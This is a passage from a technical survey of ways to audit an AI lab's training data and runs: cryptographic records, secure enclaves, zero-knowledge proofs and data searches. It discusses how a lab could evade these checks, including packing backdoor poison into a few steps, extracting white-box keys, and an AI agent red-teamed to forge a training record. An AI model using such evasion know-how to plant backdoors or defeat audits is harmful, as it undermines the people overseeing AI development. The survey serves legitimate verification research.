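
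Pr[auditor accepts | no false steps, released weights not in the record] ≤ negl(λ)

Here λ measures the strength of the cryptography, and negl(λ) is small enough to ignore. The lab therefore has almost no chance of successfully swapping the model unless it can break the hash function.

The strength of the first part depends on ε, the greatest chance that a single false step survives. Leaving out a negligible term, Liu and Sharma's formula is

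ε = 1 − *p* × *g* / *N*

where *p* is the share of steps that the core re-runs, *g* is the smallest number of weights that a hidden change must alter, and *N* is the number of weights in the model. With *p* = 1%, *g* = 21 and a billion weights, the guaranteed chance of catching a false step is about 1 in 5 billion. Even if all the steps in a 100,000-step run were false, the guaranteed chance of detection would be only about 1 in 50,000. As a worst-case promise about a large model, this is close to worthless.

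The worst case is a peculiar attack, however. The lab would have to compute the declared step honestly, so that the optimizer state is right, and then adjust 21 weights in a single row in proportions that the sketch misses. It is hard to see how anyone could teach a model a novel that way. If Tarn simply trains on undeclared text, the optimizer state normally changes as well, and the core compares that in full. Any re-run of the step then exposes the cheat, and Liu and Sharma's proof gives a much better bound for this case:

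Pr[auditor accepts] ≤ (1 − *p*)^*k*

This is the ordinary spot-check formula.

The theorem also leaves out the starting weights. A lab may begin from an existing model, and Liu and Sharma assume that the auditor, who can inspect the starting weights, would notice anything hidden in them. This assumption is optimistic, because Choi and colleagues point out that statistical tests of randomness are too loose to rule out rigged weights. An auditor could require the seed from Choi and colleagues' protocol for a model trained from scratch, but if the model builds on an older one, the exclusivity claim covers only the new training.

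### Experiments and the 2023 method

Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. They inserted undeclared text, removed declared text, and replaced declared text with undeclared text, in varying amounts. With 1% of steps re-run, the system caught all three kinds of cheating almost every time at the amounts earlier research had found sufficient to poison a model. The measured detection rates closely matched those the theory predicted.

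They also ran the memorisation test from Proof-of-Training-Data. It caught fewer of the alterations overall and was again weakest on insertions. The comparison is a little unfair because the full Proof-of-Training-Data method also has the auditor re-train suspicious segments. But Choi and colleagues themselves noted that a lab could hide an insertion by leaving out the same amount of declared data, so that the weights move a normal distance and the segment doesn't look suspicious. The new system handles this kind of substitution well.

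The other differences between the two methods mostly concern who pays and who sees what.

| | Proof-of-Training-Data | Training Witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| When checking happens | After training | During training, then a check of the record |
| Main extra cost | 1.3% of the training compute, plus re-training, for the auditor | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory, for the lab |
| What the auditor receives | Data, code and all saved weights | Record, starting weights and released weights |
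| Data must exist before training | Yes | No |
| Main trust assumption | The auditor keeps secrets | The lab cannot corrupt the attested core |

For a run that costs €100 million, 19% more training time could add as much as €19 million. Most of the extra time goes on copying the optimizer state out of the chip's memory and waiting for the program to write the record. The auditor needs little computing power by comparison, since a single processor core can check the record as it streams in, with a fixed amount of memory. The timing tests of the billion-parameter models used at most two GPUs, but a large lab trains on many thousands, and nobody has shown that the overhead stays at 19% at that scale.

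Because the program records each batch as it arrives, the scheme should in principle also work for reinforcement learning, which Proof-of-Training-Data does not cover. Liu and Sharma did not test this. The record would establish what was in each batch, but not whether the text came from the model or from a file that Tarn fed in.

The more important limitation of the detection results is that the altered text was spread evenly over the run. A lab that knows the rules would do the opposite and pack everything into a few steps. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with up to 13 billion parameters. If the core re-runs 1% of the steps, Tarn's risk of being caught depends on how many steps hold those 250 documents:

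| False steps | Chance that a re-run exposes Tarn |
|---|---|
| 250 | 92% |
| 50 | 39% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 1 | 1% |

There may be a limit to how far Tarn can go down this table. When Souly and colleagues filled between 10% and 50% of a batch with poison, the attack needed more poisoned samples in total at higher densities. They suspect that a model has to see the poison in a certain number of separate steps before it learns the backdoor, but they don't know how many. Their documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so at four million tokens per step, ten steps with 25 documents each would be only about 1% poison. That is far below the densities where they saw the effect, so ten steps might be enough, and the auditor would then miss the attack nine times out of ten. Re-running 20% of the steps would raise the chance of detection to 89%, but the lab would have to repeat a fifth of its training.

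Liu and Sharma also attacked the sketch directly. They searched for changes to a 100-million-parameter model that would alter its behaviour on certain malicious texts, leave its other behaviour alone, and keep the sketch the same. In one version, they allowed only changes that should have no effect on the sketch. Every attempt they report was still detectable from the sketch, probably because computers store weights with limited precision, so the changes never cancel out exactly. This is reassuring about the gap in the theorem, but the evidence comes from one small model and one search method.

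### A secret on the lab's own machine

All of this depends on the attested core. Liu and Sharma assume in their proof that the core is sound, meaning that a lab can forge its output only with negligible probability. A zero-knowledge virtual machine could justify that assumption. It runs a program and produces a mathematical proof that the program ran correctly, so the lab could not fake the result even if it owned the computer. Such proofs take a great deal of computing.

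Liu and Sharma built and timed a version that uses white-box cryptography instead. Its core is an ordinary program on the lab's machine, with its keys scrambled into the code so that someone who can read and run every line should still be unable to extract them. The theorem and the 19% figure therefore describe two different systems. The obfuscated program's guarantee holds only as long as nobody at the lab extracts a key or alters the code.

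A lab that stole a signing key halfway through a run could forge every later entry, but not the earlier ones, because each key is derived from a hash of the one before. If it stole the key that signs the first entry, it could fabricate the record of an entire run that never took place.

The core also shares a Python interpreter (the software that executes the training script) with the lab's code, so the lab's code could try to change the core's functions while they are running. Liu and Sharma check these functions for changes at each call and block several commands that could tamper with them. They describe this protection as "best-effort".

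Training Witnesses describes a test of the core in which an AI agent running Kimi K3, a Chinese model, was given a finished copy of the software and asked to produce a valid but false record. After eight hours, the agent had failed. The paper presents this as a minimal exercise and doesn't claim that the protection is exhaustive.

The history of white-box cryptography suggests considerable caution. In the WhibOx contest (2024), teams submitted programs that sign messages with a hidden key, and other teams tried to extract the keys. All 47 programs were broken, the strongest after almost five days. A team from Germany's federal office for information security and an independent researcher broke 46 of them. In the previous contest, in 2021, no program survived more than two days, according to *ECDSA White-Box Implementations*.

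Every contest entry had to use one standard signature scheme with one fixed key, while Liu and Sharma's core changes its key at every step. But a large AI lab would have skilled engineers, months to work on the program, and AI models that may be stronger than the one in the test. The obfuscated core could still be useful for researchers who want to back up the claims in a paper, or against a covert lab. Against a malicious lab with a lot at stake, an auditor should assume the lab will extract the key.

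### AFTUNE, where the customer checks the provider

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AFTUNE, a system that also combines a record of training with random re-runs but relies on a secure enclave instead of an obfuscated program. It covers fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. A customer sends data to a cloud provider, which fine-tunes a proprietary model without letting the customer see the weights. The provider might skip part of the work, use a cheaper model, or add a backdoor. The customer is the auditor and supplied the dataset, so it doesn't need a content claim. It wants to know that the provider trained on all of that data and nothing else.

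The provider may control all the software and machines outside the enclave and know exactly how the checks work. The base model's earlier training and attacks on the enclave are out of scope. The provider publishes a hash of the base model before any contract exists, and the checks start from that model.

Training runs on ordinary GPUs because a large model doesn't fit into an enclave, which had 16 gigabytes of memory in the experiments. Jin and colleagues therefore cut the run into a grid of blocks, each covering a few layers of the model for a few training steps. During training, the provider saves the numbers that pass between blocks and sends their hashes to the customer. After training, the customer picks some blocks, and the enclave recomputes them and reports whether the results agree within a small tolerance.

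The provider computes most of these hashes itself, but the customer can check them because each block's output is the next block's input. This chain leads back to the published hash of the base model and to the customer's own data. If the provider lies, it has to break the chain at some block, and the customer will see the break if they check that block.

The chances of detection below are for Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, with 2,048 training examples and blocks of four layers and eight steps.

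| What the provider does | What the customer checks | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Skips half of the steps | 5% of blocks, at random | 99.3% |
| Replaces 10% of the examples | 20% of blocks, at random | 35.9% |
| Replaces 10% of the examples | 10% of blocks, all where data enter the model | 97.8% |
| Alters 10% of the weights, in one step | 50% of blocks, at random | 50.0% |

Choosing the right blocks makes replaced examples much easier to detect. The run has 128 blocks, but the training data enter the model in only 16 of them, so a budget of 10% covers most of those. This works only if the provider doesn't know the customer's plan. Jin and colleagues advise customers to wait until the provider has submitted every hash before checking any blocks, because checks during training could reveal which blocks the customer tends to pick. The last row has the same weakness as Training Witnesses,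 because a single act of tampering touches one block and the customer has to be lucky to find it.

With these blocks, AFTUNE made training 21% slower, similar to Training Witnesses, but it needs far more storage. The provider had to keep 146 gigabytes for the 2,048 examples, and at that rate a job with 100,000 examples would need about 7 terabytes. Checking is also slow. The enclave took 48 seconds to check one block, so a customer who checked all 128 for certainty would wait about 100 minutes to verify a 76-second training run, unless several enclaves shared the work. That may be acceptable for a small fine-tuning job, but hardly for training a large model from scratch.

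AFTUNE protects the provider's weights better than Training Witnesses protects the lab's, because the customer learns only whether each block passed. The customer has to trust the maker of the enclave, while Liu and Sharma's auditor trusts an obfuscated program. Extracting a key from a chip is usually harder than extracting it from software, but the provider owns the machine and can open it and attach any equipment it likes.

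## Zero-knowledge proofs that need no trusted third party

Training Witnesses and AFTUNE both rely on a secret inside a machine that the lab or the cloud provider owns. A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead. Tarn can produce the proof on any computer, and anyone can check it without trusting that computer, its maker, or an auditor who has seen the data. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) presents ZkAudit, a system that uses such proofs to audit a whole training run.

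In this threat model, the lab may be malicious and cheat in any way it can. The auditor may be anyone, including a competitor, and should learn nothing except the answers to the questions it asks. The lab has to disclose the model's architecture, meaning the arrangement of its layers, but the training data and weights stay secret.

### Proving every training step

An audit with ZkAudit has five stages:

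1. The lab commits to every item in its dataset and publishes the commitments in sorted order.
2. A public source of random numbers fixes the order in which the lab trains on the items. As in Choi and colleagues' protocol, this stops the lab from planting hidden behaviour by choosing a convenient order.
3. The lab trains from random weights or from a public model. For each batch, it proves that the new weights follow from the old weights and the committed items.
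4. The lab publishes these proofs and a commitment to the final weights.
5. Someone sends the lab an audit function, which is a program that takes the data and weights and returns an answer. The lab runs it and publishes the answer, with a proof that it used the committed data and weights.

These proofs cover every step, so a lab cannot rely on a random sample missing its cheating. If Tarn added a single undeclared novel to one batch, it could not produce a valid proof for that step. ZkAudit therefore supports the use claim and, for a model trained from random weights, the exclusivity claim.

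A long training run needs millions of proofs, and forging any one would be enough to cheat. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues calculate that this lowers the security level by about 25 bits. The usual level is 128 bits, so a little over 100 remain, which is still more than any existing computer can break.

As an example of an audit function, suppose a photographer wants to know whether a lab trained an image classifier on her picture *z*. She and the lab agree on a program φ that turns a picture into a list of numbers describing its features, a measure of similarity, and a limit τ. The audit function is then:

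F = "clear" if similarity(φ(*x*), φ(*z*)) < τ for every training picture *x*, and "match" otherwise

The lab computes the features of all its training pictures, compares each with the photographer's, and publishes a one-word result with a proof. The photographer doesn't see the other pictures and doesn't have to trust the lab about the comparison.

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues ran this kind of copyright audit on 1,020 flower photographs for $108 in rented computing, or about 10 cents per picture. Their image classifiers were versions of MobileNet v2, a small network designed for phones, which has about 3.5 million weights in its standard form. They also audited a film recommender with about a million weights.

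| Audit (2024 results) | Reported cost |
|---|---|
| Does any of 1,020 training pictures resemble a given one? | $108 |
| How high does the recommender rank a given film, to within 5%? | $0.42 |
| The same question, to within 1% | $10.59 |
| How would recommendations change if the lab had trained differently? | $8,456 |

The last audit costs so much because the lab has to prove two training runs. For image classifiers, the cheapest training proof that kept accuracy within one percentage point of normal cost $282. These training costs are estimates based on timed proofs of single steps. One step on one image took 48 to 328 seconds to prove, depending on numerical precision, but only 10 milliseconds to check.

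### Larger models

Proof systems work with whole numbers modulo a large prime, while GPUs are built for fast arithmetic with short, rounded decimals. The lab also has to account for every intermediate result. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) report in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that proving one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total. The work fits on one chip only because the software handles one layer at a time.

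Provers can now handle far larger models than in 2024. Xia and colleagues cite a system that proves fine-tuning steps for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters in two to four minutes each. Proving a step still takes about 1,000 times as long as running it, and the system covers only a low-compute form of fine-tuning that changes a small set of added weights. For full training of the largest models, one published estimate of the overhead is a factor of 500,000, which would raise the cost of a $100 million run to $50 trillion. A secure enclave is much faster, but the auditor then has to trust its manufacturer.

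A lab can also save money by proving less. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a proof that covers only the finished model's performance, not its training. The lab commits to the weights, the auditor then chooses some texts, and the lab proves the model's loss on them. Proving the main operations took 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model and a 512-token text, and this time does not depend on how long the model was trained.

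An auditor could use a zero-knowledge proof to obtain a secret model's exact loss on a page of a novel. An unusually low loss would suggest that the model had memorised the page. This is again membership inference, but with a proof that the loss is correct. The auditor must still guess from the loss whether the page was in the training data.

### A proposal for the largest training runs

In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026), Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang argued that a lab could prove a very large training run with acceptable overhead if the auditor checked a random sample of the computation. Their design combines commitments made before training, hashes recorded during it, and an independent record of the traffic between the lab's machines.

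Before training, the lab publishes:

commitment = H( H(specification) ∥ root(dataset) ∥ root(*W*₀) )

Here H is a hash function, ∥ means concatenation, each root is the top of a Merkle tree, and *W*₀ is the starting weights. The specification describes one full training step, including the model's layers, the rounding rules and the seed for shuffling the data. The auditor sees only the specification's hash, so this design, unlike ZkAudit, keeps most of the architecture secret.

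The auditor then picks random documents from the committed dataset. The lab runs one training step on these documents, starting from the committed weights, and proves that it followed the specification. This ties the commitment to a computation that the lab's machines can carry out.

At every training step, the GPUs hash six sets of intermediate results from each layer, such as its input and output. The lab publishes the hashes in a chain, so it cannot later replace an entry without changing everything after it.

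However, the lab produces all of these hashes, so a dishonest lab could invent a consistent set for a training run that never happened. The design therefore includes a network tap, a device on the cables between the lab's machines. A large model is spread over many machines that exchange intermediate results, and the tap makes its own hashes of these messages. The lab's record then has to match the traffic that passed through the cables. The tap also detects whether the cluster ran more training steps than the lab declared, because each step produces a predictable number of messages.

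The auditor commits to a secret random number before training. When the run ends, the auditor signs the last entry in the chain and reveals the number, which determines the steps, layers and individual values that the lab must prove. This prevents either side from steering the selection.

To answer a challenge, the lab reloads the weights for the chosen step and repeats the computation. A zero-knowledge virtual machine then checks the selected values. For a value in a matrix multiplication, it:

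- confirms that the inputs and the result match the hashes from training,
- recalculates that one result with the same rounding as the GPU, and
- if the lab sent the value to another machine, looks for it in the tap's record of the message.

The GPU arithmetic has to be exactly repeatable for this to work, which was also the difficulty with re-training under Proof-of-Training-Data.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest checking 4,605 random values in each selected multiplication. The chance of missing every wrong value is about 10⁻²⁰ if 1% of the values are wrong, and about 1% if 0.1% are wrong. This sampling reduces the work of proving a step about 82,000-fold.

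### Estimated costs and gaps

Nobody has built the complete system. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate its cost for a training run the size of Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, on a budget of $100 million.

| Item | Estimated cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Making GPU arithmetic repeatable | $1.6–8.2 million | Measured on a 7-billion-parameter model |
| Hashing intermediate results | $0.5–1.5 million | Early tests and a target for better software |
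| Answering the auditor's challenges | $0.33 million | Calculated from an assumed proving speed |
| Total | About $2–10 million | |

The total overhead is therefore about 2–10%, but its largest part was measured on only eight GPUs. In that test, the slowdown rose from 1.6% with texts of 2,048 tokens to 8.2% with texts of 8,192, so training on longer texts could be slowed further. The estimate also omits the added overhead of splitting single layers across several GPUs, which large labs commonly do. Proving one complete step would take about seven hours on 1,024 GPUs and cost $14,000, so most challenges would cover a single operation for $12 or less.

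Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a proof of concept to take about 36 months, compared with six to ten years for special verification chips. They list thirteen open problems. The riskiest is that nobody has yet proved a full training step in a GPU's own floating-point arithmetic for a language model with even a million parameters. ZkAudit avoided this problem by training with simplified numbers. If a fundamental obstacle prevents such a proof, the protocol will need a redesign.

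The design also leaves several gaps:

- It does not cover mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, two large Chinese models, are of this type.
- Reinforcement learning and runs spread over several data centres are out of scope.
- The tap sees messages between machines but not between GPUs inside the same machine.
- The lab commits to its starting weights but does not prove where they came from, a gap that Choi and colleagues' seed would help to close.
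- The security analysis assumes that the lab and the tap do not collude.
- Faulty chips would cause roughly 100 to 1,000 random errors in a run of this size, and no test yet separates these from deliberate changes.

Storage is also a difficulty, because one copy of the weights takes up 810 gigabytes. Keeping the weights from every step of a 100,000-step run would take 81 petabytes, so the lab would keep only those from the last 100 steps, which take up 81 terabytes. Unless the lab keeps them all, it must be able to recreate any step exactly from a saved checkpoint, or the auditor must challenge each stretch of the run before the lab deletes it.

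Sampling also gives up ZkAudit's main strength. If 1% of the steps are false and the auditor checks 1,000 steps, the chance of missing every false one is about 1 in 23,000. But if only one step in a run of 100,000 is false, the auditor has a 99% chance of missing it. The protocol is much better suited to checking limits on total computing power, its first intended use, than to searching the training data for one novel. Seven random checks of the input would have a 99% chance of catching a lab that secretly doubled its training data, but it would take 49 checks to have the same chance of catching one that added 10%.

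### How much trust is left

"Trustless" fairly describes one part of these audits, checking that a stated computation took place, though even this part requires a little trust. The version of ZkAudit that Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tested depends on a set of public numbers that more than 75 participants generated together. They could forge proofs only if all of them had secretly cooperated. ZkAudit can also run without any such setup, but its proofs are then larger. In the frontier proposal, the auditor has to trust the tap, a device that serves as a third party. Rival states would have to agree on who builds and installs it.

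A bigger problem is that a proof covers the data the lab committed to but does not show that the lab described those data truthfully. Tarn could commit to a pirated novel under the label "licensed fiction", train on it, and produce a valid proof of every step. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge that an auditor needs separate evidence that the input data are valid and that the lab prepared them properly. ZkAudit also does not protect against poisoned data, because training on a poisoned document is a valid computation.

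Some facts about data cannot be computed. For example, whether a licence is genuine or a document is dangerous may depend on a person's judgement. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proves that, under a standard idealised model of hash functions, no zero-knowledge method can cover every computation that relies on an outside source for such facts. Such a method becomes possible if the source signs each answer. A publisher could, for example, sign the licences it grants, and Tarn could prove that every novel in its dataset has a validly signed licence without naming the novels. The auditor would have to trust the publisher's signature.

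The links between proofs need checking too. Sharma's (2026) master's thesis, *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training*, considers a bank that suspects a financial technology company of training on stolen customer records but cannot publish the records to prove it. In Sharma's protocol, both sides commit to their data. The company then proves that it trained correctly and proves, for each training record, whether it appears in the bank's set. Neither side has to show its records to the auditor. The protocol worked for simple statistical models with up to 23 features per record, taking about three seconds per training step. However, the training proof and the record check use different commitments, and the protocol assumes that both contain the same data, so a company might train on one table and have another checked.

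The audit function may also measure the wrong thing. In the flower audit, the result depends on the choice of features and on the limit τ. If τ is too high, a close copy counts as "clear", and the proof is valid even though the result is useless. The photographer therefore needs to understand the function or have an expert she trusts examine it. The lab also has reason to examine each function, and Waiwitlikhit and colleagues note that it may refuse to run one that reveals too much.

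Finally, a proof about one model doesn't rule out another, so Tarn could still serve customers a different one. To prevent this, Tarn could attach to each reply a proof that the certified weights produced it. This is becoming practical. Xia and colleagues list a commercial system, Attestable, that reportedly runs at 53 tokens per second for a model with 31 billion parameters. But such proofs cover only the replies that customers receive, so they wouldn't reveal a second model that Tarn kept for its own use.

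### Why the auditor needs fresh data

Auditors can also use zero-knowledge proofs to certify how a secret model behaves, for example that it is accurate or treats two groups equally. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) found in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* that several published certification schemes can pass models that behave differently on fresh data. The proofs are sound, but they apply only to the dataset used in the audit, while the auditor wants to know how the model will behave on later data.

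Luck and colleagues therefore propose a stricter definition of security. The lab may choose any model and any training data, and the auditor follows the rules but may try to learn the lab's secrets. A secure protocol must have four properties:

- **Completeness:** an honest lab whose model has the required property passes, except with a small probability.
- **Binding:** the lab cannot change its model or training data after committing to them.
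- **Zero knowledge:** the auditor learns nothing about the model except that it has the property.
- **Relaxed soundness:** a model that clearly lacks the property fails with high probability, even if the lab cheats.

The last of these is new and refers to the whole population the audit sample is drawn from, so passing on one particular dataset is not enough. It is "relaxed" because a finite sample cannot distinguish a model that just meets a standard from one that just misses it.

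Their protocol achieves this by requiring the lab to commit to its model before the auditor draws a random sample of audit data. The auditor then sends the sample to the lab, which proves that the committed model passes the audit on that sample. The audit data are therefore independent of both the model and its training set. ZkAudit allows the same order, since an auditor can choose the function after the lab has published its commitments. Liang and colleagues require this order for their test texts.

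To state the guarantee, let *h* be the model and *S* the audit sample. F is the property the auditor wants, F̃ is a slightly weaker version of it, and *f* is the test on the sample. The test must satisfy two conditions for every model:

Pr[ *h* fails *f* on *S* | *h* has property F ] ≤ *p*₁

Pr[ *h* passes *f* on *S* | *h* lacks even F̃ ] ≤ *p*₂

Luck and colleagues prove that the protocol then has all four properties if the commitment and proof system are secure. An honest lab fails with probability at most *p*₁, and a lab whose model lacks even the weaker property passes with probability about *p*₂.

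For an accuracy audit, suppose the true error rate should be at most *t*. The auditor accepts an error rate of up to *t* + δ on the sample, and can then conclude that the true rate is at most *t* + 2δ. With *n* items in the sample, both *p*₁ and *p*₂ are at most:

2*e*^(−2*n*δ²)

Suppose Tarn uses a secret classifier to remove dangerous documents from its training data and claims that the classifier mislabels at most 5% of documents. The auditor tests it on 10,000 fresh documents with δ = 2%. If the classifier mislabels no more than 7% of them, the auditor can conclude that its true error rate is at most 9%. The chance of wrongly passing or wrongly failing the classifier is below 1 in 1,000. Halving δ to 1% would lower the 9% bound to 7%, but the auditor would need 40,000 documents for the same confidence. The test documents have to resemble those that Tarn filters, because the guarantee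 covers only the population the auditor sampled.

The lab sees the sample during the audit, so the auditor cannot safely reuse it and needs fresh data for the next audit. Luck and colleagues suggest that auditors could collect new data regularly, hide the sample with more elaborate cryptography, or keep checking the model on real users' queries. They leave a comparison of these options to later work.

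The remedy does not help when the property depends on the training data. Differentially private training, for instance, limits how much a model can reveal about any one person's record, and an auditor cannot test this by supplying new documents. The lab chooses the training data, so the auditor needs some assurance that the records are genuine. Luck and colleagues suggest that each person could sign their own record and the lab could prove that every signature is valid, but they have not worked out how to do this efficiently or shown that it would be secure.

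## Questions put to a private dataset, from remote queries to secure enclaves

A lab can also keep its dataset on its own machines and run an auditor's searches there. EleutherAI and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tried this on a non-public training set. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data* describes the pilot, in which outside evaluators searched for biological material without seeing any of the documents.

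EleutherAI played the lab and hosted more than 200,000 documents. Most were ordinary web text, but the UK's AI Safety Institute had supplied a private collection with a lot of information about three organisms: *Bacillus subtilis* (a soil bacterium), the influenza virus and RSV, a common respiratory virus. These are fairly harmless and stood in for more dangerous pathogens. The search had five steps:

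1. The evaluators received mock data, with the same structure as the real data but invented contents.
2. They wrote a search program and tested it on the mock data.
3. They sent the program to EleutherAI, which could approve it or ask for changes.
4. EleutherAI ran the approved program on the real data.
5. EleutherAI inspected the results and released a summary.

The program used TF-IDF, a standard method that ranks a document highly if it contains the search term many times and few other documents contain that term. None of the three searches returned more than 0.03% of the dataset. In the table, recall is the share of relevant documents that the search returned, and precision is the share of returned documents that were relevant.

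| Search term | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| influenza | 57% | 21% |
| RSV | 60% | 11% |
| subtilis | 79% | 79% |

The search for influenza missed 43% of the relevant documents, and about four in five of those it returned were irrelevant. OpenMined points out that the aim was a yes-or-no answer, which doesn't require finding every document. If the search finds each relevant document with a probability of 57%, it will miss all of them only about 1.5% of the time when a dataset has five, but 43% of the time when it has just one.

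Low precision also affects yes-or-no answers, because a search that returns mostly irrelevant documents will probably return some even when the dataset contains nothing relevant. Somebody therefore has to read the results before answering "yes". In the pilot, EleutherAI, the party under audit, read them.

OpenMined could calculate these scores because it knew which documents were relevant. A real auditor would not know this about a lab's private data, so OpenMined advises auditors to measure a search's accuracy on their own data first. EleutherAI links to the code.

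The arrangement has two gaps. First, the lab sees the questions. If Tarn reads a program that searches for a certain novel, it learns what the auditor suspects and can delete the novel before running the search. A publisher would also have to send Tarn phrases from any unpublished book it was worried about. Second, nothing proves that the hosted data are the data used in training. OpenMined acknowledges that auditors need better evidence that the agreed search ran on the promised data. Even with that evidence, Tarn could have promised one dataset and trained on another.

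### Hiding the questions in an enclave

A secure enclave can keep both the auditor's questions and the lab's data private, because each side encrypts what it sends in and neither can read the other's material.

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest test of this kind of mutual secrecy, which involved a model rather than a dataset. AVERI, an institute that audits AI companies, tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on unpublished safety questions. Both the model and the questions were loaded into an enclave on Google's cloud service.

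Each side also wanted to keep some of its code secret, which made it harder to agree on a program. Trask and colleagues solve this by letting each side black out parts of its code, provided the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list. No function on the list can send data out of the enclave, so the other side can approve code it cannot fully read. An auditor could use the same method to hide how it searches a dataset.

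*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) states that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". That assurance still requires some trust in Google. An enclave is meant to keep data private unless the cloud provider and the chip maker collude, but here Google was both the cloud provider and the lab. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) notes that Google's own services signed and verified the attestation. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild every part of the enclave's software to confirm that it matched the published version, and AVERI accepted that it could not inspect some of the model's code.

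Trask and colleagues put the extra computing at under 5%, based on Nvidia's measurements. Reaching agreement takes more effort. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes an earlier test in which Anthropic and the UK institute tried a small public model on five rows of data. Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes, of which the data transfer and the run took 71 seconds.

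Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, set out six security goals for auditing a model in an enclave:

- The attestation identifies the exact model.
- It also identifies the exact version of the audit.
- The model and the audit data stay secret.
- Outsiders can inspect the enclave's software and rebuild it.
- Nothing from one session remains in the next.
- Users can later verify that a reply came from the audited model.

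Most of these goals also apply to a dataset if the attestation identifies the dataset instead of the model. The last goal does not, because an enclave that has only read a dataset cannot certify which model the lab trained on it.

Enclaves can also fail because of ordinary software errors. The security firm Trail of Bits found several flaws in an enclave system that Meta built to process private WhatsApp messages, and Meta then fixed them. The firm's *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains that any input the attestation does not cover can give an attacker a way in. The next section covers attacks on the chip itself.

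### A language model that reads the data

A keyword search for "influenza" cannot show whether a matching document explains how to make a virus more dangerous. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) proposes using a language model for such judgements. The model controls a program in an enclave, here called the enclave agent, which inspects the lab's files and answers the auditor's questions.

1. The lab signs a ticket that limits the session, for example to 40 questions and 50 file requests per question.
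2. The lab starts the enclave agent, whose code is public, and both sides check its attestation.
3. The lab hashes every file in the dataset and signs the list of hashes.
4. The auditor sends a question. To answer it, the agent can ask the lab for a list of files, a particular file or a search. It checks each file against the signed list and stops the audit if the hashes differ.
5. The agent answers "true", "false", "unsure" or "error", and a simple filter blocks any other output.
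6. The agent and the lab sign the answer together with a running hash of everything they have exchanged.

At the end, both sides receive a detailed log of the agent's reasoning, but only the lab has the key to read it. The auditor can use a second language model to break a broad question into many small ones and combine the answers into a verdict.

The limit on questions caps how much the auditor can learn. If *K* is the number of questions and *A* the number of possible answers, then

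information released ≤ *K* × log₂ *A*

Forty questions with four possible answers each can reveal at most 40 × 2 = 80 bits. A 256-bit secret key would take at least 128 answers, so the auditor could not extract it in one session, though four sessions might be enough.

### How reliable were the answers?

Rowstron tested the system on code from 21 published computer science papers instead of on training data. There were five questions about each paper. Two were about whether the code matched the paper, and the other three were about whether the code was complete and tested, whether it was of production or prototype quality, and whether its cryptography was correct.

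| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Two questions about the match, with the right paper | 37 of 42 verdicts were "yes" |
| The same two questions, with a randomly chosen wrong paper | 42 of 42 were "no" |
| Three questions about the code alone, asked in both runs | 18 of 63 verdicts changed |
| Review by a second AI tool with full access to the code | It disputed 11 of 105 verdicts |

The five verdicts other than "yes" in the first row appeared correct when Rowstron checked them. For example, one repository lacked the changes to the operating system that its paper described. The 42 correct rejections are less impressive, because a randomly chosen paper is usually about something else. A trial on Rowstron's own project was more encouraging. The draft paper described a limit on the number of questions, and the system detected that the code did not yet have one.

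The verdicts on the code alone were much less stable. Between runs, 29% changed, although they should not have depended on which paper the auditor supplied. For cryptography, 8 of 21 verdicts changed, five of them between "yes" and "no". Rowstron considers most of the changed verdicts borderline and suggests reporting probabilities. But if the enclave agent reported probabilities in steps of 10%, each answer could release about 3.5 bits instead of 2.

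Rowstron also advises auditors to read the full verdict, not just the final word. But the auditor's own model writes the verdict without seeing any of the code, so its explanation can be wrong. One verdict described insecure home-made cryptography, but the second tool found only a standard library, used correctly. In an audit of a lab, such an error would be a false accusation.

In three of the 11 disputed cases, the second tool gave the same one-word answer but disagreed with the reasons. The second tool and the enclave agent both ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so they could have made the same mistakes without anyone noticing.

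The test differed from a real audit in other ways. Rowstron simulated the enclave, and the agent sent what it read to Google's servers. A lab that did this would show its training data to another AI company, possibly a competitor. Running a smaller model inside the enclave would avoid that but might produce worse answers. Seven of the 21 audits used more than the suggested 40 questions, and the longest used 54.

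Size is a bigger obstacle for training data. The code repositories held 3 to 26 megabytes each, and an audit took between 20 and 85 minutes. Tarn's dataset has ten million documents. If each is a separate file, 40 questions with 50 requests each would let the agent open at most 2,000 files, or 0.02% of the dataset. The agent would have to rely on search, which Tarn runs, so Tarn could leave the novels out of the results. Rowstron's agent can detect this if it later opens a file that an earlier search should have returned, but it may never have a reason to open the novels.

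The enclave could instead process every document. Schnabl and colleagues found that running a language model with 8 billion parameters in an enclave on an ordinary processor cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 without the enclave and $0.12 on a GPU. At those prices, if Tarn's documents average 1,000 tokens, processing all ten million would cost about $580,000 in the enclave and $12,000 on the GPU. GPUs with built-in enclaves, like the one in the Google pilot, should bring the cost much closer to $12,000.

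### A weekly question, worked through

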